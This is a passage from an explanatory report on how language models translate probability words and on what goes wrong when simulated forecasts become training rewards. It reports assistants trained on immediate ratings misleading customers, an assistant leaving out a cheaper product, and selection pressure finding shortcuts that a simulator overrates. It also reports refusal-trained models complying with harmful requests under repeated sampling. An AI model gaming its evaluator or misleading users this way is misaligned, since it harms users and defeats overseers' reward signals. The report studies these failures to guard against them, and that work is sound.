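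The human averages are less exact than they look. In the table by Duan and colleagues, the average for "rare" comes from 187 ratings, compared with 1,304 for "very unlikely". A few high answers can also pull an average well above what most readers understand by the term. If nine people take "rare" to mean 1% and the tenth takes it to mean 50%, the average is 5.9%. The same table lists "not possible" at 10% and "almost impossible" at 8%, so some of its low entries are probably too high.

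Even if the table were exact, it would have no term between "impossible", at zero, and "highly improbable", at 5.2%, and the firm's threshold falls in that gap. If the firm used these readings, it would make the backup after every forecast except "impossible", and it could not tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. The European terms divide low probabilities more finely, but "uncommon" covers 0.1% to 1%, a range that also includes the threshold.

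### Which words models read consistently

In an early comparison, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what probabilities 17 expressions conveyed in short stories, then compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but was 15 percentage points off for "likely" and 10 off for "unlikely" and "little chance". GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" also differed by 65 points between English and Chinese prompts.

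Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern in how four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) interpreted these terms. The human figures come from the pooled health studies.

| Word | People | Chatbots, average | Lowest to highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0–20.5% |
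| Possible | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% |
| Common | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% |
| Very likely | 84.3% | 82.2% | 77.0–90.0% |

The chatbots largely agreed with one another and with people on "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", but disagreed widely on "possible" and "common". Their readings of "rare" differed by only 4.4 points, but the highest was nearly four times the lowest. In the database example, the expected damage would be 24 units at the lowest reading and 90 at the highest.

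Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert 11 probability expressions into whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each model saw each expression ten times, without any context. They compared the answers with human estimates from an older synthesis of 20 studies. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Models and people differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Jackson and colleagues found instead that chatbots gave "possible" a lower number than people did, so a correction for this word based on one set of models and prompts may not suit another.

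Petridis and colleagues also found that models gave higher numbers than people to most of the other words. People's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to almost 96%. The difference seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence is weak. When a model writes that a side effect is "unlikely", a human reader may therefore understand a lower probability than the model would give for that word, and be falsely reassured. However, the human studies are decades old, so some of the difference may come from changes in how people use the words.

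Petridis and colleagues tested how much information models lose when they translate numbers into words. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked the same model in a separate query to turn the phrase back into a number. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models had larger average errors than the roughly 25 points that would result from always answering 50.

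An average error of 4.5 percentage points hardly matters for a 60% risk, but an error of that size could turn a 1% risk into 5.5%. The test used whole percentages from across the scale, so it could not measure errors among very small risks. A risk of 0.1%, for example, would have to be entered as 0% or as at least 1%. The test's 11 words also did not include "rare", so it does not show how newer models interpret that word.

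Small models made another kind of error when Petridis and colleagues asked them to explain the number they gave. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes rated "impossible" near zero, sometimes at 50%, and at least once at 90%. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was judging how likely the prompt's wording was to appear in ordinary text. A developer who uses a small model to convert a simulator's words into probabilities could introduce similar errors. Asking for an explanation made most models' repeated answers more consistent, but it did not bring them closer to the human figures, and it increased the differences between models.

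### What happens when a model uses the word

Duan and colleagues studied a different question, namely how often a model's answers are right when it uses a particular expression. They prompted models to include phrases such as "very likely" in their answers to exam questions, then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values predicted which answers were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, some results were far from the human readings:

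| Phrase | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 67.7% |
| Very likely | 85.3% | 35.5% |
| Likely | 65.5% | 0% |

These figures reflect GPT-4o's mistakes as well as its use of words, so they don't show that "likely" means 0% to GPT-4o, although the paper presents them as a difference in meaning between models and people. If GPT-4o writes "very likely" when it is 85% confident but is right only a third of the time, the phrase accurately describes its confidence, which is too high. The fitted values may also be unstable, since some phrases are scarce and the training set contained 300 questions per dataset. Several phrases, including "can" and "very likely", have exactly the same value, which suggests that few answers determined it.

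A firm that only wants to know what to expect when its simulator writes "rare" could still use the method, by collecting all the cases with that word and counting how many ended in a loss. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o's phrases to predict whether its answers to grade-school mathematics problems were correct, the AUROC was 0.41 with the human readings of the phrases, which is worse than chance (0.5), and about 0.6 with the fitted readings. Rare harms require much more data, since estimating a 0.1% loss rate to within half its value would take about 15,000 independent cases with the same word.

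*IDEA* (2026) describes a way to learn what words such as "unlikely" mean when a particular language model uses them. The method fits the words' values together with a statistical model of the language model's judgments. It keeps the words in their natural order, so "unlikely" cannot get a higher value than "likely". But if the data consist only of the language model's own judgments, the result can match those judgments and still be wrong about the world.

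### When the translator has its own opinion

When a model converts someone else's expression of uncertainty into a probability, its own estimate of whether the statement is true may affect the answer. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 expressions, 94 people and 10 models. The first test used statements that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked what probability Maria had in mind. Seven models matched the typical human answer better than individual people did on average.

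Belem and colleagues then used trivia statements that were clearly true or false. The task was still to report the speaker's confidence, so whether the statement was true should not have mattered. But the six best models rated the speaker's confidence an average of 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. When the speaker said "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. On 400 further statements, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap, between about 6 and 17 points.

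The effect can appear in ordinary writing. In an example from June 2024, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two short texts that each called a finding "probable". For the text about human causes of climate change, it wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For the text claiming a link between early vaccination and autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. Both headlines shifted the stated certainty toward ChatGPT's own estimate of whether the claim was true. This may be desirable in a headline, but it misreports how certain each text was.

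Suppose a simulator is given the firm's logs and outputs a warning that data loss is "possible", and a second model converts that warning into a number without access to the logs. If the second model treats such migrations as safe, it may lower the number and discard the evidence behind the warning. The effect is probably smaller for an uncertain event than for plainly false trivia. Combining the warning with general knowledge can be sensible, but it should be a separate step so that the firm can see both the simulator's estimate and the adjustment.

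### Common events and grave consequences

People interpret the same probability word differently depending on the event it describes. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, summarize two such effects. People take a word to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare (the base-rate effect). They also take it to mean a higher probability when the consequences are more severe, even if the events are equally common (the severity effect). For example, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, though the researchers treated the two as equally prevalent.

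Politeness may explain the severity effect. Speakers tend to soften bad news, so a listener who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor thinks it quite probable. Raising the estimate this way makes sense only if the speaker does soften bad news. If a simulator uses the same words for mild and severe harms that are equally likely, a reader who raises the probability because the harm is severe counts its severity twice, once in the probability and again in the −1,500 for lost data.

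For a rare disaster, the two effects work in opposite directions. A reader might take "possible data loss" to mean a lower probability because data loss is unusual, and a higher one because it is so damaging. The findings don't show which effect would be stronger. Both effects differ from the decision weights in the previous section because they change the probability a reader thinks was meant, before the reader weighs that probability in a choice.

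Researchers have only partly tested the severity effect in models. Jackson and colleagues varied the severity of the medical condition and whether the question sounded anxious. Readings changed significantly with severity or anxious wording in 33 of 40 combinations of model and word, but the paper does not give the direction, so the result doesn't show whether models share the human effect. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the context from investment advice to medical advice had little effect on GPT-4's readings of 23 phrases, but the study did not vary severity within either context.

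*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the opposite translation, from probabilities to words. Nine models chose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe simulated predictions on subjects as different as severe drug allergy and trips to see the northern lights. Context alone could affect which phrase a model chose, but the contexts differed in subject as well as severity. The lowest probability tested was 5%, more than ten times the firm's threshold.

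None of these studies varied an event's base rate the way the human experiments did. Belem and colleagues found a difference between true and false statements that looks like an extreme form of the base-rate effect, but knowing that a statement is false is different from knowing that an event is rare. A direct test would hold the word "rare" constant and vary the event's frequency and severity separately.

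Severity has a clearer effect on whether a chatbot gives a number. When Jackson and colleagues did not require one, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 30.9%. The odds of getting no number were about three times as high for severe conditions and almost five times as high for anxious questions.

### Fixed scales and numbers beside words

Some organizations try to prevent misunderstandings by assigning probability ranges to such terms. In the American intelligence agencies' standard, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same phrase for 0 to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0 to 1%. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale but not on the climate panel's, so a simulator's prompt has to define the terms it uses.

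A scale also needs category boundaries at the probabilities where decisions change. The climate panel's lowest category contains both the 1% and the 0.1% risk of data loss, so a simulator could apply the scale correctly and the firm still wouldn't know what to do. Categories that each cover a factor of ten, like most of the European ones, suit small risks better, and the firm could place one boundary at its threshold of 0.46%.

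Models may misuse even a well-designed scale. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but sometimes chose a weaker phrase for a higher probability. They did this even when the prompt gave the central probability, so poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the errors. The study's measure only checks the order of the phrases and penalizes unused ones, so a model could score well while using phrases outside their official ranges, for example by calling a 20% risk "exceptionally unlikely".

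A program can convert numbers into fixed terms without a language model, but human readers still have to interpret them. Readers often ignore a report's definitions, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues point out (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019). A writer can repeat the range each time a term appears, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

The order of the word and the number may matter too. In an experiment described in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers who saw "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to apply the phrase to outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it, including ones that had never occurred. With "20% chance (unlikely)", this tendency disappeared and the answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one. Yet people asked to put a number on "unlikely" say about 20%, so the meaning researchers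 find depends partly on whether they ask for a probability or an example.

### Percentages and frequencies

Numbers usually give patients a more accurate idea of how likely side effects are than words do. In *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of written health information, verbal descriptions raised people's estimates for rare side effects by about 10 percentage points compared with numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins, whose average estimate was 18% when they read "rare" and 2.1% when they read the numerical equivalent. Even 2.1% is more than twenty times the upper limit of the European definition of "rare". In the studies behind the meta-analysis, only 9 to 50% of people given a number gave the correct probability afterwards.

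Frequencies such as "3 in 1,000" help some readers. In one experiment in the review of package inserts, with 187 people, absolute frequencies improved accuracy for two of four side effects. Frequencies also let a simulator express small risks. A form that accepts only whole percentages turns 3 in 1,000 into 0%, while a question about 10,000 similar migrations allows 30 as an answer. But the review's experiments tested how well people understand a given risk, so they provide no evidence that a model estimates risk more accurately when asked for a frequency.

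A number can also be as vague as a word. Ulmer and colleagues note that people often use round numbers as approximations, and that a precise figure from a machine can suggest more knowledge than the machine has. If a simulator writes "0.1%" whenever a harm seems remote, the figure means no more than "rare". The firm can look for this by checking whether the simulator gives the same few figures for very different actions.

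A clear number can still reflect poor judgment. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive numerical probabilities are poorly calibrated and overconfident. Models' probabilities can be too, as Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts of unlikely events in Nel's test showed. But when a forecast is a number, an evaluator can measure the error. If the simulator's forecast is only "rare" and data loss happens in 1% of cases, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or "rare" meant 1%.

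## What goes wrong when the forecast becomes a reward?

A firm that relies on a bad forecast makes one bad decision, but when developers use the forecast as a reward for training a model, the same error can affect every decision the model makes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, receives a score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds that scored well. Training is therefore a search for responses that the consequence simulator rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

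Developers have begun to train agents on predicted consequences. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) presents a method that turns a simulator's predictions into training signals for an agent. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes WMRL, which rewards a research agent according to a language model's predictions of how the agent's proposals will turn out. After training, the agent can act without the simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that such an agent may keep biases it learned from imagined experience, and by then there is no forecast to inspect.

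### Advice judged by its simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues designed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS, January 2025) to fix a fault in ordinary training on human feedback. Evaluators usually rate a chatbot's advice as soon as they have read it. Their rating depends on what they expect to happen, so a chatbot can raise it by making them too optimistic. RLHS shows them an outcome first:

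1. A simulated customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see the products' features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer chooses a product or buys nothing.
3. A language model simulates what follows, for example that the television turns out to lack 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two such conversations in the light of their outcomes and picks the better one.
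5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of advice that the evaluator preferred.

The other two tasks were restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. They scored true utility as −1 if the chosen product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for one assistant, Llama-2-7B, in the shopping task, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

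| When the evaluator judged the advice | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced an assistant that pleased customers but misled them. Using simulated outcomes in training largely corrected this, even when the small model generated them.

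A study with 200 people supports the result. Participants were about equally satisfied at first with chatbots trained on immediate feedback (3.74 out of 5) and chatbots trained with RLHS (3.69). After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, average satisfaction fell to 2.65 in the immediate-feedback group but was almost unchanged in the RLHS group, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with RLHS, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. The participants learned the products' actual features, so the study tested the finished chatbots and not the accuracy of the simulator.

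None of these tasks included a rare severe harm. The worst possible outcome was a product without the required feature, and a table showed which features each product had, so there was no small probability to misjudge. A small risk of a television catching fire, for example, would not have changed its score.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complex processes with many stages. They also prove that judging only the first N steps of an outcome changes the comparison between two policies by at most

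γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount applied to each later step and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. This bound covers consequences that arrive after the simulation stops, but not consequences that the simulator predicts wrongly. It also grows with the range of rewards. A range of 1,510, as in the database example, makes it 755 times looser than a range of 2.

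They also argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because the simulator isn't given the conversation. This is an advantage, since the assistant can't use the conversation to make the forecast more optimistic. But the assistant can still learn to recommend actions for which the simulator's forecasts are already too optimistic.

A failure case in the paper comes close to this. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained with RLHS mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome covered only the purchased product, so the evaluator had no information about the cheaper one, and training could not penalize the assistant for leaving it out.

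### How selection finds the blind spot

A simulator can value almost all proposals correctly and still give the highest reward to harmful ones. Suppose an agent proposes ways to migrate a database, and 99% of its proposals include a backup. The simulator correctly values these at +3. The other 1% skip the backup and have a true value of −5.1, but the simulator values them at +8.49 because it estimates the chance of data loss at 0.1%.

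Averaged over all proposals, the simulator's score is too high by only 0.14 units. Now let the system generate n proposals and carry out the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling. It picks a shortcut whenever there is at least one among the n proposals, which has a probability of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Proposals | Chance of picking a shortcut | Average score of the pick | Average true value |
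|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.05 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.52 | 2.23 |
| 100 | 63% | 6.48 | −2.14 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 8.49 | −5.10 |

The score improves at every step while the true value falls, and with 47 or more proposals, the firm loses money on average. With 1,000 proposals, the score is too high by 13.59 units, a hundred times the average error before selection.

This happens because the errors fall on the proposals that score best. Suppose instead that the simulator adds the same 13.59 units to a random 1% of all proposals, whether or not they are shortcuts, and is accurate on the rest.

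| Proposals | Average score of the pick | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 4.29 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 11.59 | 2.97 |
| 1,000 | 16.59 | 3.00 |

For a single proposal, the two simulators have the same average score and average error. After selection, the second simulator's scores are just as inflated as the first's, but the firm loses nothing because nearly all the overrated proposals include a backup. An evaluator who measures only the average size of the errors can't tell the simulators apart.

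The number of proposals determines when such a fault appears. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if two score functions differ only in the top fraction δ of responses, the average true values of their picks differ by at most

(r_max − r_min) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

where r_max and r_min are now the highest and lowest true values. The fault therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. In the migration example, δ is 1%, so a test with five proposals would look reassuring and a deployment with 500 would not.

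### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

Developers usually try to limit such damage with a KL penalty, a training cost for moving a model's output distribution away from that of a starting model. With P for the trained model's distribution over responses and Q for the starting model's, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

and training maximizes the average reward minus β times this quantity. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The hope is that the reward is reliable near the starting model, where developers collected the data for it.

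*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this hope fails. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper, the reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially.

For heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence from the starting model below any chosen level. To build one, take the responses with a reward above some high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. For high thresholds, the cost in KL divergence is roughly

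(c/t) × ln(1 / Q(reward > t))

The table gives the cost for c = 10, including the smaller terms that this approximation leaves out. Under the starting model, the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
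| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same average reward with less and less KL divergence by producing rarer and more extreme responses. The divergence stays at about 10 nats if the tail is light, because extreme rewards are then so rare that making them more common requires a large divergence.

If the true value V is light-tailed, its average stays close to the starting model's whenever the KL divergence is close to zero. The policy therefore gets an enormous reward without any real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of the argument holds even if the error depends on V.

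Light-tailed error is less harmful because a very high score is better evidence of a high true value. With heavy-tailed errors, such a score is most likely the result of one huge error, so it provides almost no information about the true value. If the tails are light enough, a huge error is so unlikely that a high true value probably contributed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero, provided that the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true value has no upper limit.

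The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow large, possibly along with the true value. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target.

A different penalty can close this loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily than KL does. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the penalty rises with the threshold. In the paper's experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, this penalty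 kept rewards closer to true quality than KL did.

### What reward models' scores look like

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether two reward models, which are trained to score responses, produce heavy-tailed scores. Both models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on the random sequences, which were ambiguous.

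Since random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also searched for sequences with very high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and add more than 13 nats of KL divergence. That is far more divergence for the gain than in the heavy-tailed case, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Later evidence is consistent with this but limited. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tail of scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, closely matched a truncated normal distribution. The examples it shows are partial answers to a mathematics problem, with 5,000 scores each. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard parametric model of extreme values or check whether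 their estimates stayed stable as the model's threshold changed.

Light-tailed scores don't guarantee that picking the highest-scoring answer helps. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question, each known to be correct or incorrect. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. One of the models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling, apparently the same one that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed. When it picked the best of 32 programs, its choice was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one.

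The other 59 combinations had no such fault, so a harmful top end seems to be the exception. But 32 answers per question are too few to reveal a fault that affects one answer in 10,000. The tests also marked answers only as right or wrong, so a slightly faulty program counted the same as a destructive one.

Light-tailed scores can cause harm when their errors depend on the true value of the response. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but vary most among the worst responses, best-of-n selection does worse than a random choice once n is large enough. The very highest scores then come from the responses whose errors vary most, whatever their average quality. In one simulation where this happened, the score still ranked pairs of responses correctly 83% of the time.

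Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline sets in. Suppose correct answers have the higher average score but incorrect answers have the wider spread, both normally distributed. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at around

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this is about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 1, it is only about seven.

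Yano and colleagues use the formula to decide when to stop sampling, without knowing which answers are correct. They split the scores into two groups and assume the group with the higher average belongs to the correct answers. In the migration example, the shortcuts would have the higher average, so the method would treat them as correct. A method that uses only the scores can't detect a harm that raises them.

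### Bounded scores and unbounded harms

A language model that judges simulated outcomes usually rates them on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. Such a reward can't be heavy-tailed, so the theorem about unlimited reward doesn't apply. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that it can cause other problems if the true value is heavy-tailed. For instance, if developers clip a trading agent's profits and losses to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss at the limit to a much larger one.

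The same problem arises with the database even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose the judge gives 5 to a slow, safe migration, 7 to a fast one and 0 to data loss. If 1% of the rollouts for the shortcut end in data loss, its average rating is

0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 0 = 6.93

and training favours the shortcut. For the backup to win, data loss would need a rating below −193. Stretching the scale so that 0 stands for −1,500 and 10 for +10 restores the right order on paper, but a backup then gets 9.95 and a fast migration 10. A judge who gives whole numbers can't express the difference.

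Comparisons between two outcomes, as in RLHS, lose even more information about severity. If the evaluator sees one rollout for each action, the shortcut looks better in 99 of 100 comparisons. The usual method for turning comparisons into rewards sets the difference between two rewards to the log-odds of winning, so the shortcut's reward is ln(99) ≈ 4.6 higher than the backup's. This difference would be the same if the hundredth rollout ended in bankruptcy. Better forecasts would not help, because the comparisons don't record how much worse the bad outcome is.

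Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light tails does not apply either, because it assumes that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has no upper limit. The judge's error depends on the true value. If a migration's true value is −1,500 and the judge gives it a 7, the error is about 1,500 units, and it grows with the size of the harm. The true value of a migration also has an upper limit.

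They show with an example why independence matters. The true value V is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal and averages zero, but it occurs only when V is between −1 and 1. Among responses with very high scores, nearly all owe the score to the error, so V stays within that range. (The paper gives the limit of its average as 0. It should be 1, because even within the range a higher V makes a high score likelier, but the conclusion that V stops growing is right.)

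A KL penalty gives some protection when the score is bounded. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With scores from 0 to 10, no response can become more than e^(10/β) times as common as before. The next table applies this to a judge who sees no data loss and rates the shortcut 7 and the backup 5.

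| β | Share of shortcuts | KL from the starting model (nats) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 5.05 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 5.14 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.99 | 5.71 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 4.6 | 6.99 | −5.06 |

A strong penalty keeps shortcuts rare, but it limits real improvements just as much, because it measures only how far the model has moved. If the original model takes a shortcut in one proposal in a hundred, even a policy that always takes it has moved only ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats. Rényi divergence also gives 4.6 nats for that policy, so it can't rule the policy out either. It helps when a policy shifts toward extremely rare responses, but one in a hundred is not that rare.

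The outcome differs from catastrophic Goodhart in two ways. The score can't rise beyond the top of the scale, so no one can spot the problem from an absurdly high reward. And the true value can fall far below the starting model's level, limited only by the size of the harm, whereas in catastrophic Goodhart it returns to that level. Training on forecasts leads to this outcome only if the simulator overrates harmful actions and the model proposes them often enough for training to reinforce them. RLHS improved true utility in its tests, where the simulator had no serious blind spot of this kind.

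### Real outcomes and human review

Training doesn't have to rely on simulations alone. WMRL, for example, carries out some of the agent's proposals at every training step and uses the results to rescale the predicted rewards. But the rescaling preserves the order of those rewards. If the simulator predicts a higher reward for shortcuts than for backups, the correction can at most make the two rewards equal, which would still give the agent no incentive to choose backups over shortcuts.

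*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* instead tests a few of the proposals that its simulator rates highest and adds the results to the records from which it predicts. The new results can change the ranking, and the tests check for errors among the proposals most likely to be selected. If the firm tests 300 random proposals on copies of the database, about three will be shortcuts, and the chance of seeing any data loss is 3%. If it tests the 300 highest-rated proposals from a large pool, all will be shortcuts, and the chance is 95%. If it tests only the ten highest-rated, the chance is about 10%.

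Tests can also reveal a loss without changing the reward enough to favour backups. After 300 shortcuts, there is still a 20% chance that the average result favours shortcuts over backups. A harm ten times rarer and ten times worse has almost the same expected loss, but 300 tests would probably not reveal it. Clipping large losses to a fixed range during training would also discard most of the information from the one case that matters.

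If training misses the harm, it will eventually show up in deployment as real data loss. By then the model may take the shortcut in nearly every migration, so about one in every hundred migrations would lose data.

Human reviewers can object to a plan before it causes a loss. For example, an engineer can object to a migration plan without a backup even if every simulated outcome looks fine. This works for dangers that the reviewer already knows and can spot in the plan. If reviewers judge by the simulated outcomes, as evaluators do in RLHS, they also miss any harm the simulation omits. If they judge by the assistant's own account of its plan, they must again predict consequences from what it tells them, which is the weakness that RLHS was meant to remove. Using a language model as the reviewer adds another risk, since models often miss risky steps in long records.

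Reviewers can still improve their chances of catching the problem by choosing which plans to review. In the example, the agent's most highly rated plans all lack a backup. Someone who reads ten of them and asks why they score so much higher than the rest would notice this at once, while ten plans picked at random would probably all include the backup.

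## Can prompting and sampling bring unlikely severe consequences to light?

The firm can learn about the risk of data loss from a simulated outcome only if that outcome includes data loss. Developers can make this more likely by drawing more rollouts, sampling from a distribution in which losses are more common, or prompting the simulator to look for harms. Most of these methods help with either finding a harm or estimating its probability, but not both.

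### How many rollouts a rare outcome needs

If data loss appears in 0.1% of the simulator's rollouts, a set of 100 independent rollouts has about a 90% chance of containing none, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

| Share of rollouts with data loss | Chance that 100 rollouts contain none | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
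| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its value takes about 15,000 rollouts. If one loss turns up among the first hundred, the estimate at that point is 1%, ten times too high.

Developers often lower a model's temperature, which makes likely words even likelier and unlikely words rarer. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each candidate word's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A loss that depends on one word with a probability of 1% then appears in only about 0.01% of rollouts. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest word, so even a thousand rollouts will all be identical.

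Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that sampling one answer per request can greatly underestimate how many harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each at temperature zero. When it gave 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1, it complied at least once with 74%. The ranking of models also changed, as Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after about 1,000 answers.

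Another language model judged these answers, and there were so many that even a tiny error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if the model never complied. The real error rate was probably lower, since only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B produced a flagged answer. The firm has the same problem if it uses a model to search rollouts for data loss. If 0.1% of rollouts involve data loss and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the flagged rollouts are false alarms.

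However accurate the count, it measures only how often the simulator writes about data loss. If the real risk is 1% and the simulator's rate is 0.1%, more rollouts will bring the estimate closer to 0.1%, not 1%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of rollouts by drawing them from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the rare outcome is more common. The analyst then corrects for the change by weighting each rollout. With P(x) for the simulator's probability of writing rollout x, Q(x) for the proposal's, and h(x) equal to 1 if the rollout contains data loss and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k rollouts is

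(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

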